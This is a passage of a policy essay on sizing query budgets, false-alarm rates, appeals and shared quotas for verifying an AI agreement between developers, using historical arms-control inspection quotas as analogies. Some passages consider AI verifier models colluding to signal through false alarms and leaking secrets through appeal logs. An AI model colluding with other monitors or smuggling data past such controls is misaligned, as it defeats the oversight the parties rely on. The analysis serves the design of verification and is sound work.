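The IAEA's experts recognised early that they had to limit false alarms as well as missed diversions. Cochran records that the agency's advisory group made the false-alarm probability one of its four detection goals. Slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) still give the goal as 5 percent. The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives 1 percent as an example and explains that inspectors choose the figure before the test to limit the number of discrepancies they have to investigate.

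Testing more often also produces more false alarms. Burr, Bonner and colleagues write in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards* that accounting systems raise an alarm when the material missing from a plant's books exceeds two to three standard deviations. If a plant balanced its books monthly and the errors were independent, a threshold of two would cause at least one false alarm in 24 percent of years, and a threshold of three in less than 2 percent.

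### A second check before anyone sees the result

A second verifier could examine each flagged record before any verdict is released. If the two verifiers made mistakes independently and at the same rate, both would wrongly flag the same record only one time in a million. A compliant developer would then fail only 0.03 percent of its audits, and the second check would reveal no additional information.

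Requiring both verifiers to flag a record raises the miss rate. If each independently misses one violating record in three, the detection probability falls from 87 to 74 percent, and restoring it takes about 450 checks instead of 300.

Two AI models will probably make some of the same mistakes. If half of the false flags come from innocent jobs that look suspicious to any model, a compliant developer still fails 14 percent of its audits even with a second check. A second check therefore removes random errors well but helps much less with cases that are hard to judge.

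The parties also need a rule for disagreements. Cankaya would release nothing and investigate, which treats every disagreement as a fault. A majority vote among five models from different companies would avoid most of these deadlocks, and three of the models would have to collude to send a signal through a false alarm.

### A separate budget for follow-ups

None of these measures eliminates false alarms, so the parties also need to limit how much information failed audits can leak. With one audit a quarter for five years, the verdicts reveal at most 20 bits. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per check, a compliant developer would face about five follow-ups in that time and could leak about 415 bits. If every audit failed, it could leak 1,600 bits. Allowing one follow-up a year would limit the total to 400 bits.

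A cap on follow-ups creates a new opportunity to cheat. At the same false-alarm rate, there is a 59 percent chance that a compliant developer's first three audits of the year will use up its only follow-up. The developer could then cheat in the last quarter, knowing that nobody could investigate until January. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 5 percent lowers this chance to 14 percent. The agreement could also carry an unresolved failure over to the next year, provided the developer had to keep the records.

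Alternatively, follow-ups could come out of the verifying party's ordinary query budget. The verifying party would then have no reason to want false alarms, and the inspected party could predict its total leakage. But an inspected party that was cheating might cause a few innocent-looking alarms early in the quarter to exhaust the verifying party's budget. With separate budgets, it could exhaust only the follow-up budget, and the ordinary audits would continue.

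The parties could also restore the queries used in a follow-up that uncovers a real violation, so that the verifying party would not hesitate to pursue a serious suspicion. But each side would then have another reason to dispute whether an alarm was real, because the answer would affect future access.

### Explanations before accusations

A follow-up doesn't have to begin with 40 questions. Nuclear inspectors begin with the records and the operator's explanation. The IAEA's glossary calls a mismatch between records, or between the records and what inspectors observe, a discrepancy. Most of the work is finding out whether it has an innocent cause. If inspectors find defective items in a sample, they calculate what further sample to take. The agency may conclude that declared material is missing only if nobody can explain the discrepancy.

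An anomaly, which is more serious, is an unusual condition that might result from diversion or that prevents the agency from reaching a conclusion about the state. Anomalies can include a large gap in the accounts, tampering with the agency's equipment, refusal of access, or a question that remains open after follow-up. An inspected party therefore can't escape suspicion by refusing to explain.

The agency reports the results of each inspection to the state, usually within 60 days, noting any discrepancies and whether inspectors have resolved them. If the state's information and explanations remain inadequate, the agency can carry out a special inspection, which may add to the routine number of inspections or cover places outside the usual ones. The agency and the state must first consult without delay, though a separate provision covers urgent cases.

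The agency also ignores amounts below about 0.002 of a significant quantity, or 16 grams of plutonium, when it asks states about international shipments that do not match the records of receipt. This avoids many inquiries. It also gives a cheat a known limit to stay under, although it would take 500 such shipments to add up to one significant quantity.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, states should similarly try to settle doubts first by exchanging information and consulting each other, whenever possible. They keep the right to request a challenge inspection, so a state suspected of cheating can't prevent one by prolonging the consultations.

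The two developers could adapt this procedure. After a failure, the verifier would tell only the inspected party which record it flagged. The inspected party would send the verifier an explanation, and the verifier would release one bit to show whether it accepted the explanation. The 40 questions would follow only if the verifier rejected it. If explanations cleared nine in ten false alarms, the average follow-up leakage would fall from 21 bits an audit to about 2.3. Telling the verifying party which of the 300 records caused the alarm would raise this average to 4.5 bits.

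The explanation has to stay inside the verifier because the two developers are competitors. A state, by contrast, explains itself to an international agency with confidentiality rules. The timetable would also have to be shorter, since a developer could finish a three-week training run well before a 60-day deadline. A cheating developer that was told which record had failed would learn which method of concealment to abandon.

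### Appeals and a public log

The auditor in a box, the prototype in which a language model carries out a jointly signed plan, comes with a proposal for handling such explanations. The premise is that if a flag is wrong, some further fact would show this. The flagged party has a limited time to supply that fact by correcting the data, adding to it, or proposing another question whose answer would clear the party. The model considers the appeal inside the box under instructions that both parties have signed, so the monitoring party cannot widen the inquiry and the monitored party cannot use the appeal to smuggle data out.

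The proposal puts the burden of proof on the flagged party because an innocent party should have the evidence and a guilty one should not. On this reasoning, the model can be more sensitive, since appeals will correct the extra false alarms. The argument is plausible for a job whose purpose the developer can document. It is less convincing against a state that can forge supporting records, and it does not help when a breakdown left no trace.

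A cheat could also keep appealing until something worked. If each appeal had a 5 percent chance of fooling the model, at least one of ten attempts would have about a 40 percent chance of succeeding. The proposal therefore includes a public log that nobody can edit, which records every rejected query and the outcome of every appeal. An honest party's log would contain an occasional correction, while a cheat's would contain a long series of rejected attempts. The agreement could also limit the number of appeals.

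The log itself can leak secrets. For each successful appeal, the model writes a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." At up to 17 bits a token, five tokens could carry 85 bits, slightly more than the 40-question follow-up that the appeal was meant to avoid. Under a strict budget, the model would instead choose from a fixed list of reasons, and a choice from 16 reasons would carry at most four bits.

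## How governments negotiated inspection quotas

Negotiators of a nuclear test ban also had to deal with false alarms. An earthquake in the Soviet Union could look like a secret explosion, and checking meant sending foreign inspectors onto Soviet territory. Between 1958 and 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to agree on how many such visits to allow each year. They failed, but their records show where each side's number came from. Two later missile treaties did include inspection quotas.

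### Earthquakes that looked like explosions

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a test ban. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, summarises their conclusions. A network of 170 control posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons, but the instruments often could not tell an explosion from an earthquake. To find out which it was, inspectors would have to search the area for radioactive debris and perhaps drill for it.

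Within months, the Air Force analysed a new series of American underground tests and reported that small earthquakes were harder to identify and far more common than the scientists had thought. In July 1959 President Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told him that about 1,715 Soviet tremors a year were as strong as a half-kiloton explosion. Unless the United States inspected all of them, he said, it had a negligible chance of identifying even one of a series of small tests. If five tests were hidden among that many earthquakes, seven random inspections would have about a 2 percent chance of including at least one test, and 100 inspections about a 26 percent chance.

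The Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes. Its work was so secret that no one discovered the mistake for several years. By March 1963 Romania's delegate in Geneva was quoting American politicians who called the overestimate "a monumental error" and traced it to records from 1932 to 1936. The American delegate had replied that his government used the best data then available, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1963).

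### A quota in place of a veto

The Soviet Union at first wanted the right to veto any inspection. In May 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suggested to Eisenhower that the two sides instead agree on a number of visits, so that they wouldn't need to vote on each one. He thought "no large number would be necessary", because the mere possibility of a visit would have a "sobering effect". Under a query budget, the inspected party similarly gives up the right to refuse individual questions in return for a limit on how many it must answer.

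American officials were already thinking of inspections as a sampling problem. At a meeting in June 1959, they heard that the statistician John Tukey was studying how to choose which tremors to inspect. They also discussed a "budget of 100 inspections per year", which some thought would very probably catch any violation, though John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, thought it was not quite enough.

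By 1960 the Americans had tied the quota to the number of earthquakes. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* sets out the rule, which appeared in a paper from McCone's commission. The quota would be either 20 percent of the tremors located above magnitude 4.75 or 30 percent of those that remained unexplained. Magnitude 4.75 corresponded to an explosion of about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union had about 100 earthquakes of this size a year, and the Geneva scientists' methods would leave about 60 of them unexplained, so either percentage gave a quota of about 20.

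A percentage quota gives each secret test the same chance of inspection however many earthquakes there are. At 30 percent, inspectors have about an 83 percent chance of visiting at least one test in a series of five. The commission wanted the treaty to describe the quota as a technical determination and to provide for periodic revision. For smaller tremors, however, it proposed about 50 inspections a year and acknowledged that it had chosen this number on political grounds.

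The percentage rule also meant that better instruments would reduce the quota. At the same meeting, Albert Latter of RAND reported that moving the 21 planned Soviet control posts closer to the earthquake zones would leave only 12 to 15 percent of earthquakes unexplained. Inspecting 30 percent of those would mean about four inspections a year. McCone saw that the United States could offer fewer inspections in exchange for more posts or the freedom to choose their locations.

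### From 20 inspections to seven

In July 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year without a veto. The American figure then fell in stages:

| Date | American figure | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1959 | 100, in internal discussion | "No large number" |
| 1960 | About 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
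| Early 1963 | 7, with 5 or 6 as a fallback | 2 or 3 |

New evidence explains some of this fall. In 1962 an American research programme called Vela found that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than earlier estimates implied. At a White House meeting that August, President Kennedy said that, as he understood it, his defence secretary now thought six inspections would be enough. The transcript in *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali, 2001) also shows how closely the administration was watching Congress. William Foster, head of the US arms control agency, had just had breakfast with four senators. One of them, Richard Russell, accepted that the new science could justify fewer inspections but said he would fight any treaty that gave up international supervision of the control posts.

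A misunderstanding then made the gap harder to close. In December 1962 Khrushchev agreed to two or three inspections a year, believing he was accepting an offer of two to four from the American negotiator Arthur Dean. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. Kennedy added that he had hoped the Soviet Union would match this reduction from the earlier American demand of 12 to 20.

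Soviet negotiators asked Foster in January 1963 for specific values linking the quota to the number of stations and unexplained tremors. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records that he doubted an exact relationship existed and said political judgements were involved. The Soviet delegate Nikolai Fedorenko answered that if the Americans could halve their quota, the original figure must have had no foundation. A quota based on unexplained earthquakes should fall when there are fewer of them, so his objection was not quite fair. But new evidence cannot explain the whole fall from ten to seven within a few weeks, and Kennedy had privately authorised Foster to settle for five.

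### Three inspections and the fear of spies

The Soviet Union offered two or three inspections but did not claim to have calculated that number. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22*, the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, said Moscow objected in principle to even one inspection and had made the offer to help the Americans with their difficulties at home. He said the figure was a basis for agreement, not for bargaining. The Soviet view was that each country's own seismic stations were enough to police the ban.

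Khrushchev told the British ambassador that March that the scientists who favoured inspections were helping their governments to "introduce spies into the USSR". Burr and Montford consider his suspicion partly justified. Eisenhower had valued inspections as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union, and the KGB had caught Oleg Penkovsky, an officer who passed military secrets to the West, a few months before Khrushchev's remark. Khrushchev later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The British Admiralty had a similar fear between the wars.

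Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable safeguard against inspectors spying on the way to a site. But he would not limit inspections to the earthquake zones, because an unexplained tremor where earthquakes were rare would be the most suspicious.

### What the two numbers could achieve

Neither government seems to have published the chance of detection that its number implied, but Foster's estimates allow a rough calculation. McCone, by then director of the CIA, recorded a conversation with Foster in the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). Foster expected 40 or 50 unexplained tremors a year in the Soviet Union and thought American intelligence might rule out as many as half. He considered six inspections acceptable.

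Suppose there are 45 unexplained earthquakes in a year and the Soviet Union also carries out five secret tests. The inspectors choose at random among the 50 tremors and recognise any test they visit. In the third column, intelligence has first ruled out none of the tests but about half of the earthquakes, leaving 22. In the last column, there is a single secret test and no help from intelligence.

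| Inspections a year | Five tests, random choice | Five tests, after intelligence | One test, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 47% | 7% |
| 5 | 42% | 67% | 11% |
| 7 | 55% | 81% | 15% |
| 10 | 69% | 92% | 22% |
| 20 | 93% | Nearly 100% | 43% |

If the inspectors choose at random, going from three inspections to seven roughly doubles the chance of catching a series of five tests. Ruling out half of the earthquakes helps nearly as much, since three inspections then do better than five random ones. Good intelligence could therefore make about as much difference as the four inspections that separated the governments. However, the United States could hardly have promised the Senate a result that depended on secret sources. McCone pointed out that Foster was relying mainly on intercepted communications, which the Soviet Union could cut off by using land lines.

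The figures also depend on how likely inspectors were to recognise a test when they visited its site. In December 1959 Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, wrote that an inspection had a "very small" chance of success. If inspectors recognised a test on half of such visits, seven random inspections would have a 31 percent chance of exposing a series of five tests, and three inspections would have a 14 percent chance.

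Nearly everyone involved was thinking about deterrence, so neither side needed detection to be certain. Eisenhower's secretary of state said in 1959 that the president wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence". The formula for the deterrence threshold implies that seven inspections, with a 55 percent chance of detection, would deter a government that stood to lose at least 83 percent as much if caught as it hoped to gain. With three inspections and a 28 percent chance, the loss would have to be about 2.6 times the gain. Foster's staff thought the Soviet Union could probably get away with one small test, or perhaps a few, but not with a meaningful series. The last column of the table gives some support to the view that one or a few small tests could escape detection.

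### What counted as one inspection

The governments also disagreed about what to settle first. Tsarapkin wanted to set the number of inspections and leave the procedures for later, because he thought the Americans were using technical questions to push the number up. Foster replied that a quota was useless if the rules could prevent an inspection from taking place. In March 1963, Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, asked "the number of what?" to sum up the American position.

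The American delegation answered this question in Geneva a few days later. Each of its seven inspections would work roughly as follows:

1. The United States and Britain would name a tremor, supply readings from at least four seismic stations to show where it happened, and declare that they could not identify it as natural under criteria in the treaty.
2. The host could offer its own data and an explanation. If this did not settle the matter, the other side could use one of its inspections.
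3. A team of 20 to 28 people would search an area of up to 500 square kilometres from the air and on the ground. Fourteen would be American and British experts, and the rest would come from countries outside both alliances.
4. The host could send an equal number of observers and keep the team out of a sensitive defence site. The other side could then carry on with the rest of the inspection or cancel it without losing it from the quota.
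5. If the team wanted to drill, its leader would have to give notice within five weeks of starting.

Soviet inspectors would have had the same rights in the United States and Britain. Seven inspections a year would have covered at most 3,500 square kilometres, less than 0.02 percent of the Soviet Union. Requiring evidence before an inspection would also have limited spying, because inspectors could not have chosen a place just because it interested them. An AI agreement could likewise require evidence before a verifying party asked about a particular record, but that evidence might reveal what the party already knew.

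Many of the terms remained unsettled. The Americans had asked for ten automatic seismic stations on Soviet territory and then for seven, while the Soviet Union offered three. In February 1963 Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, worried that his own government had no clear position on much of the treaty. *Memorandum from Wiesner to Fisher, February 12* listed ten groups of open questions, including who could review the choice of which tremor to inspect, whether an excluded site could block an entire inspection, and what would count as a nuclear explosion. An agreement on five inspections might therefore have failed over another term.

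### Wiesner's way round the impasse

By June 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections and the United States wanted seven, with no sign that the Soviet Union would accept five or six. In *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, Wiesner told Kennedy that he could not tell whether Khrushchev wanted a test ban at all. Khrushchev might be driving a hard bargain, or politics at home might prevent him from going above three. Wiesner proposed a formula that would let Khrushchev stay at three.

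The proposal relied on the fact that about three quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in two small, remote areas, the Kurile Islands and the Kamchatka peninsula. Neither contained much that the Soviet Union needed to hide, apart from a missile target area in northern Kamchatka and a naval base, which the treaty could exclude. The United States could therefore accept three inspections anywhere in the Soviet Union and ask for three more limited to these two areas. Wiesner argued that this would deter secret tests about as well as six inspections anywhere. A smaller version, with two extra inspections only in the Kuriles, would be about as good as five anywhere.

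The arithmetic supports him. If the 45 unexplained earthquakes follow the same pattern, about 33 of them are in the two areas and 12 are elsewhere. An inspector who could make six inspections anywhere would do well to make four in the two areas and two elsewhere. This gives a 45 percent chance of catching five tests hidden in the two areas and a 51 percent chance of catching five hidden elsewhere. Wiesner's formula allows the same division, so the restriction doesn't lower the inspector's chances of detection. It also reduces the harm to the host, because at least half of the visits go to places with few secrets.

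Wiesner also wanted to combine the annual quotas into a single five-year quota. Foster had pointed out in January that, with three inspections a year, the United States would have to save one until almost the end of each year, because the Soviet Union could test freely once the last inspection was over. This would tie up five of the 15 inspections over five years. With a single quota of 15, the United States would need to keep only one in reserve.

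The Soviet Union had objected that the Americans could use a five-year quota all at once and then break the treaty. In response, Wiesner proposed a yearly maximum. His preferred version allowed 15 inspections anywhere and ten in the Kuriles over five years, with yearly limits of four and three respectively. The average would be five a year, but the United States could make up to seven when it was suspicious, so each side could have claimed that it had kept its number.

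Averell Harriman, Kennedy's envoy to the final talks, had a longer version of the proposal by 19 June, but it came too late to be tried. When the talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three inspections he had accepted, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The three governments quickly agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor from a distance. The treaty needed no inspection quota because it left underground tests legal, and the superpowers continued them for decades.

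### Quotas in two missile treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a quota in the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned intermediate-range missiles. Article XI gave each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and ten a year for the last five. The total was 185, not counting the initial checks of declared sites and the permanent post at Votkinsk. The quota fell broadly in line with the workload, since the two sides had three years to destroy the missiles. Inspectors could look inside any structure, vehicle or container at a declared site if it was large enough to hold a banned item.

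The right to inspect ended in 2001, after 13 years, although the ban had no end date. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Baker counts the development of a banned type of missile among the violations that nuclear verification systems detected. But inspectors had no quota left when the United States made its accusation. A falling quota makes sense if the task is to count items before and after their destruction. It is less suitable for an AI agreement, because the temptation to start a forbidden training run may grow as chips improve.

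According to Baker, the two countries accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles, where more was at stake. New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads under the treaty's counting rules. It allowed each side 18 inspections a year, divided into two types:

| | Type One | Type Two |
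|---|---|---|
| Yearly limit | 10 | 8 |
| Where | Bases for long-range missiles, missile submarines and heavy bombers | Sites such as storage and repair facilities, with no deployed weapons |
| Main purpose | To check the declared number of deployed missiles and the warheads on them | To check declared missiles and launchers that are not deployed, and confirm conversions and eliminations |

The warhead count at a missile base resembles AI verification designs in which a developer commits to its records before learning which ones the verifier will choose. When the inspectors arrived, the host told them how many warheads were on each deployed missile at the base. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the host opened its front section for them to count the warheads. The host could cover each warhead to hide its design, as long as the covers did not prevent an accurate count. If the host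 said an object on the missile was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. Since the host had already declared the number, the inspectors learned almost nothing new from a count that matched it.

Ten such counts a year provide useful but limited evidence. Suppose a country has 400 missiles and has secretly put extra warheads on 20 of them. If the other side uses all ten Type One inspections on randomly chosen missiles, it has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20 in a year. If the extra warheads stay in place for three years, the chance rises to 79 percent. By contrast, a secret nuclear test is over in a moment, so inspectors may not get a second chance to find it.

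New START also shows that a right to inspect is of little use without cooperation. Both sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, during talks on resuming them, Russia barred American inspectors from its sites, arguing that sanctions and travel restrictions put its own inspectors at a disadvantage. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, though it said it would keep to the limits on weapons. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, so no inspections took place for almost six of its 15 years, despite the quota of 18. An automated verifier already on the site would avoid the travel problem, but its host could still switch it off.

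### Who decides what is adequate

The test-ban talks illustrate the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's thesis that "adequate" verification is a political judgement. Daley applies it to 1963 and concludes that neither the Soviet figure of three inspections nor the American figure of seven came from a technical expert. The Soviet delegates said so openly about their figure, and Foster nearly said the same of his.

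Officials with the same evidence also reached different conclusions because they wanted different things from a treaty. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought the United States faced more risk without a test ban than with one, even if the Soviet Union sometimes cheated. The Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that anyone could verify a ban, and also believed the country needed to keep testing to stay ahead. A larger inspection quota would have addressed only their doubts about verification.

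Opponents of a test ban warned that explosions could be muffled in underground cavities, and they had some technical basis for this. Latter had calculated that a large enough cavity could make a 100-kiloton test look like a half-kiloton one. Robert Bacher, who led a government study of the problem in 1959, reported that the theory had survived severe scrutiny. But hiding even a ten-kiloton test would take a hole of about a million cubic metres and cost two to four million dollars. Supporters of a ban could also argue that such a hole would be hard to dig unnoticed. Daley expects similar arguments about AI, and expects some people to demand better monitoring mainly to prevent an agreement.

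Even if Gallagher's thesis is right, some numbers are more defensible than others because, as Daley notes, instruments have limits, evasion has costs, and false alarms have measurable rates. Nobody could honestly have claimed that seven random inspections would deter a series of small tests when there were thought to be 1,715 earthquakes a year that could be mistaken for tests, but the claim was at least plausible with 45. The error in the earthquake data therefore made a comprehensive ban look unverifiable while Eisenhower was deciding whether to pursue one.

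Statistics are much less useful for choosing between similar numbers of inspections. On the assumptions above, six random inspections have a 49 percent chance of catching at least one of five tests, and seven have a 55 percent chance. No calculation could show that six were too few and seven were enough. A government could reasonably have accepted six instead of seven in exchange for better seismic stations or firmer rights of access. But some years later, a critic complained in the Congressional Record that the American position on inspections had not changed since 1963, despite enormous advances in seismology.

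One remedy is to agree on the technical facts before anyone has to defend a proposed quota. A Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas for monitoring nuclear tests, and negotiators later used those ideas in the comprehensive test ban treaty of 1996. Daley thinks an AI agreement would need much shorter rounds of joint testing, because the technology changes too quickly for a process that long.

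### Comparing 31 agreements

If adequacy depends only on the danger, the most dangerous weapons should have the strictest verification. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, a study published by Uppsala University, tested this with data on 31 arms control agreements. They gave each one a score from 0 to 100 based on six features:

- the number of verification mechanisms
- how much access inspectors get
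- whether inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether inspections are automatic or a party can delay or refuse them
- provisions for national means of monitoring, such as satellites
- how many stages of a weapon's life the verification covers

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk weapons, but there were large exceptions:

| Agreement | Score |
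|---|---|
| START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | 48.82 |
| Open Skies, on observation flights | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |

Biological weapons could kill enormous numbers of people, yet the convention that bans them scores about half as high as a treaty on observation flights. Wan and colleagues attribute such exceptions to the politics of the negotiations. They argue that the American treaties with Moscow scored well because both sides had the same reasons to insist on strict verification and the same power to do so. Treaties with many members had weaker verification even when the weapons were equally dangerous. This fits Gallagher's thesis, but microbes are also much harder to count than missiles, and a comparison of 31 agreements cannot separate the effects of politics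 from those of technical difficulty.

Wan and colleagues think that states are more likely to accept reporting duties and checks triggered by particular events for AI than deep access to models and training data. Their scores depend on the weights they chose, which count the number of mechanisms and the depth of access most heavily. An interactive version lets readers change the weights and see how the ranking shifts.

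The study is less useful for choosing the size of a quota, because its six features don't include the number of inspections allowed. A version of New START with three inspections a year instead of 18 would get the same score.

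## Dividing a budget among several parties

The quotas in the test-ban talks and the missile treaties governed inspections between two sides. An AI agreement might cover several developers in several countries, each wanting to question all the others. A verifying party would then have to divide its queries among the parties it inspects, and an inspected party would need a limit on how much its questioners could learn in total.

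### Dividing queries among inspected parties

Suppose a verifying party has 60 queries to divide between two developers. Each query to the larger developer has a 5 percent chance of exposing a violation. Each query to the smaller one has a 10 percent chance, because that developer has fewer records among which to hide a violation. These figures and the calculations below are illustrative.

| Queries to the larger developer | Queries to the smaller developer | Detection at the larger | Detection at the smaller |
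|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 79% | 96% |
| 36 | 24 | 84% | 92% |
| 40 | 20 | 87% | 88% |

If both developers cheat, dividing 60 queries into 36 for the larger developer and 24 for the smaller catches the most violations on average. A split of 40 and 20 is better for deterrence because it leaves neither developer an easy opportunity to cheat. If each developer complies once the detection probability reaches 80 percent, 32 queries deter the larger and 16 deter the smaller, for a total of 48. An even split of 60 queries would not deter the larger developer, because it would receive only 30.

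*Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* (Avenhaus and Kilgour, 2004) gives the general rule for an inspector dividing a fixed supply of staff, equipment or time between two parties. In its model, inspections can miss violations, and more effort always raises the chance of detection. If each added unit of effort raises that chance by less than the one before, the inspector should split its effort between the parties in fixed shares. If each added unit raises it by more, the inspector should put all its effort into one party, chosen at random.

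The two developers are an example of the first case. The second case can arise when one piece of evidence is not enough. Suppose the verifying party has 20 queries for two identical developers, each query has a 5 percent chance of flagging a violation, and a developer fails the audit after two flags. If each developer gets 10 queries, each has a 9 percent chance of being caught. If a coin toss decides which developer gets all 20, the one chosen has a 26 percent chance of being caught, so each faces a 13 percent chance before the toss.

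With 120 queries, however, splitting the budget is better. Using 60 on each developer gives an 81 percent chance of catching either one, while using all 120 on one developer chosen at random gives a 49 percent chance. When detection requires several flags, it is therefore better to concentrate a small budget and spread a large one.

Concentrating the budget on one developer works only if the choice stays secret, because a developer that knew its rival had been chosen could cheat safely. It also puts all of that quarter's leakage on the developer chosen by the coin flip. Twenty queries with four possible verdicts each could reveal up to 40 bits of that developer's secrets.

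Avenhaus and Kilgour warn that rules fixed in advance for distributing inspections can be very inefficient. In the first example, a treaty that required equal numbers of queries for each developer would need 64 to deter both, instead of 48. The extra 16 would all go to the smaller developer, which would reveal more information without making the agreement any safer.

### More countries, and different temptations

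*An inspection game with multiple inspectees* (2007) extended this model to any number of countries, each acting in its own interest, while the inspector assigns staff to facilities. According to the survey *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), the method separates the problem of assigning staff from that of dividing the budget. Deutsch, Golany and Rothblum later found formulas that solve a similar game directly.

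Equal detection is the right goal only if the parties are equally tempted to cheat. Suppose a 50 percent chance of detection deters the larger developer, but the smaller one has more to gain from cheating and is deterred only at 90 percent. The larger developer then requires 14 queries and the smaller one 22, even though each query is more likely to detect cheating at the smaller developer. An agreement that openly set budgets this way would have to state which members were trusted least, and few would sign it.

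In *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources*, Avenhaus and Canty (2011) look for a rational way to divide inspections among states, mainly under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They use formal game theory partly because the treaty originally stressed objectivity. A formula applied to every state is easier to defend than an official's opinion of each, though someone still has to estimate what each state would gain by cheating.

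The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) must divide a limited number of inspections among states. It inspects plants that make listed chemicals, as well as a random selection of other chemical plants that could make ingredients for weapons. Sengupta and Hassan (2018), in *Optimal Site Selection Strategy for Inspection Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, report that it inspected 521 of more than 4,560 of these other plants between April 2000 and December 2007 and found no violations. The convention requires an "equitable geographical distribution" of these inspections, and member states argued for years about what that meant.

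From 2002 to 2007, the OPCW chose plants to inspect by picking a state, with the same chance for each, and then a plant within it. A state with four plants was as likely to be chosen as a state with 100, so each plant in the first state was 25 times as likely to be inspected. If a state's chance had been proportional to its number of plants, inspectors would have spent most of their time in a few industrial countries and almost none in the rest.

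Sengupta and Hassan looked for the rule that would catch cheating in the largest number of countries. They counted countries instead of violations because a single discovery could justify closer inspection of that country. The best simple rule made a country's chance of selection roughly proportional to the square root of its number of plants, so a country with 100 plants was about five times as likely to be selected as one with four. In 2008 the OPCW adopted a new rule that was close to this.

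The best rule they found caught only about 4 to 10 percent more cheating countries than the worst they compared. However, they assumed that every plant was equally likely to be violating, "for mathematical simplicity as well as political correctness". An inspector with good intelligence about particular plants could probably do better than any of these rules.

The convention also limits how many of these inspections a state must accept in a year. The maximum is three plus 5 percent of its plants, or 20 if that is lower. A state with 40 plants accepts at most five, and any state with 340 or more accepts at most 20. No plant receives more than two a year. An AI agreement could use a similar formula to cap a developer's exposure, however large its business grows.

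### When several rivals share the answers

If each verifying party has a separate budget, an inspected party's total exposure can exceed what any one budget allows. If five states may each make 40 queries with four possible verdicts, each state can learn at most 80 bits alone, but together they can learn up to 400 bits by sharing the answers. The inspected party might forbid sharing, but it would have little chance of discovering a breach.

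The solution is a passive quota, which limits how many queries a party must answer from everyone combined, whereas an active quota limits how many a party may ask. With a passive quota of 40, the five states together can learn at most 80 bits, however they divide the queries and whatever they tell each other.

The table shows four arrangements for one inspected developer, at a 5 percent chance of detection per query. The pooled figures assume that no two states ask the same question.

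| Arrangement | Most the answers can reveal | Detection if all five share | Detection for a state that sees only its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 queries for each state | 400 bits | Nearly 100% | 87% |
| 40 in total, 8 for each state | 80 bits | 87% | 34% |
| 40 in total, 20 for one state and 5 for each of the others | 80 bits | 87% | 64% for one, 23% for the others |
| A shared inspectorate asks 40 and reports to all | 80 bits | 87% | 87% |

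Under a passive quota, sharing answers helps every party except one that is cheating. Five states that pooled their answers would have fairly strong evidence, but each would have only weak evidence if it trusted just its own. They would also have to coordinate their questions, because if all five asked about the same eight suspicious jobs, they would use all 40 queries and still have only a 34 percent chance of detection.

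NATO faced this problem with the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited the tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy weapons of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. That year, the alliance set up the Verification Coordinating Committee to coordinate inspections and avoid duplicating them (NATO, *Verification Coordinating Committee (VCC)*). The allies kept their results in a shared database called VERITY. By September 1994, they were sharing information from it with former opponents, including Russia and Ukraine (NATO, 1994). Joint teams from allied and partner countries had carried out almost 200 inspections in 18 months.

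An AI agreement should therefore assume that allies will pool what they learn. A passive quota limits how much information gets out, but not how many rivals receive it. If the answers revealed a valuable training method, five competitors could copy it instead of one.

### The CFE quotas

The treaty's *Protocol on Inspection* based passive quotas on "objects of verification". These were mainly military units that held limited weapons, together with places such as storage sites and airfields where the weapons were regularly present. Each state declared its objects and had to accept inspections of a fixed percentage of them:

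- 20 percent in the first 120 days, to check the declarations
- 10 percent a year for the next three years, while states destroyed or converted surplus weapons
- 20 percent in the following 120 days, to check the results
- 15 percent a year after that

The yearly percentage was lowest during the reductions because inspectors could watch those without using the quota. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI lists the objects that each state declared in February 1991, before the Soviet Union broke up. Applying the percentages to some of them gives these quotas:

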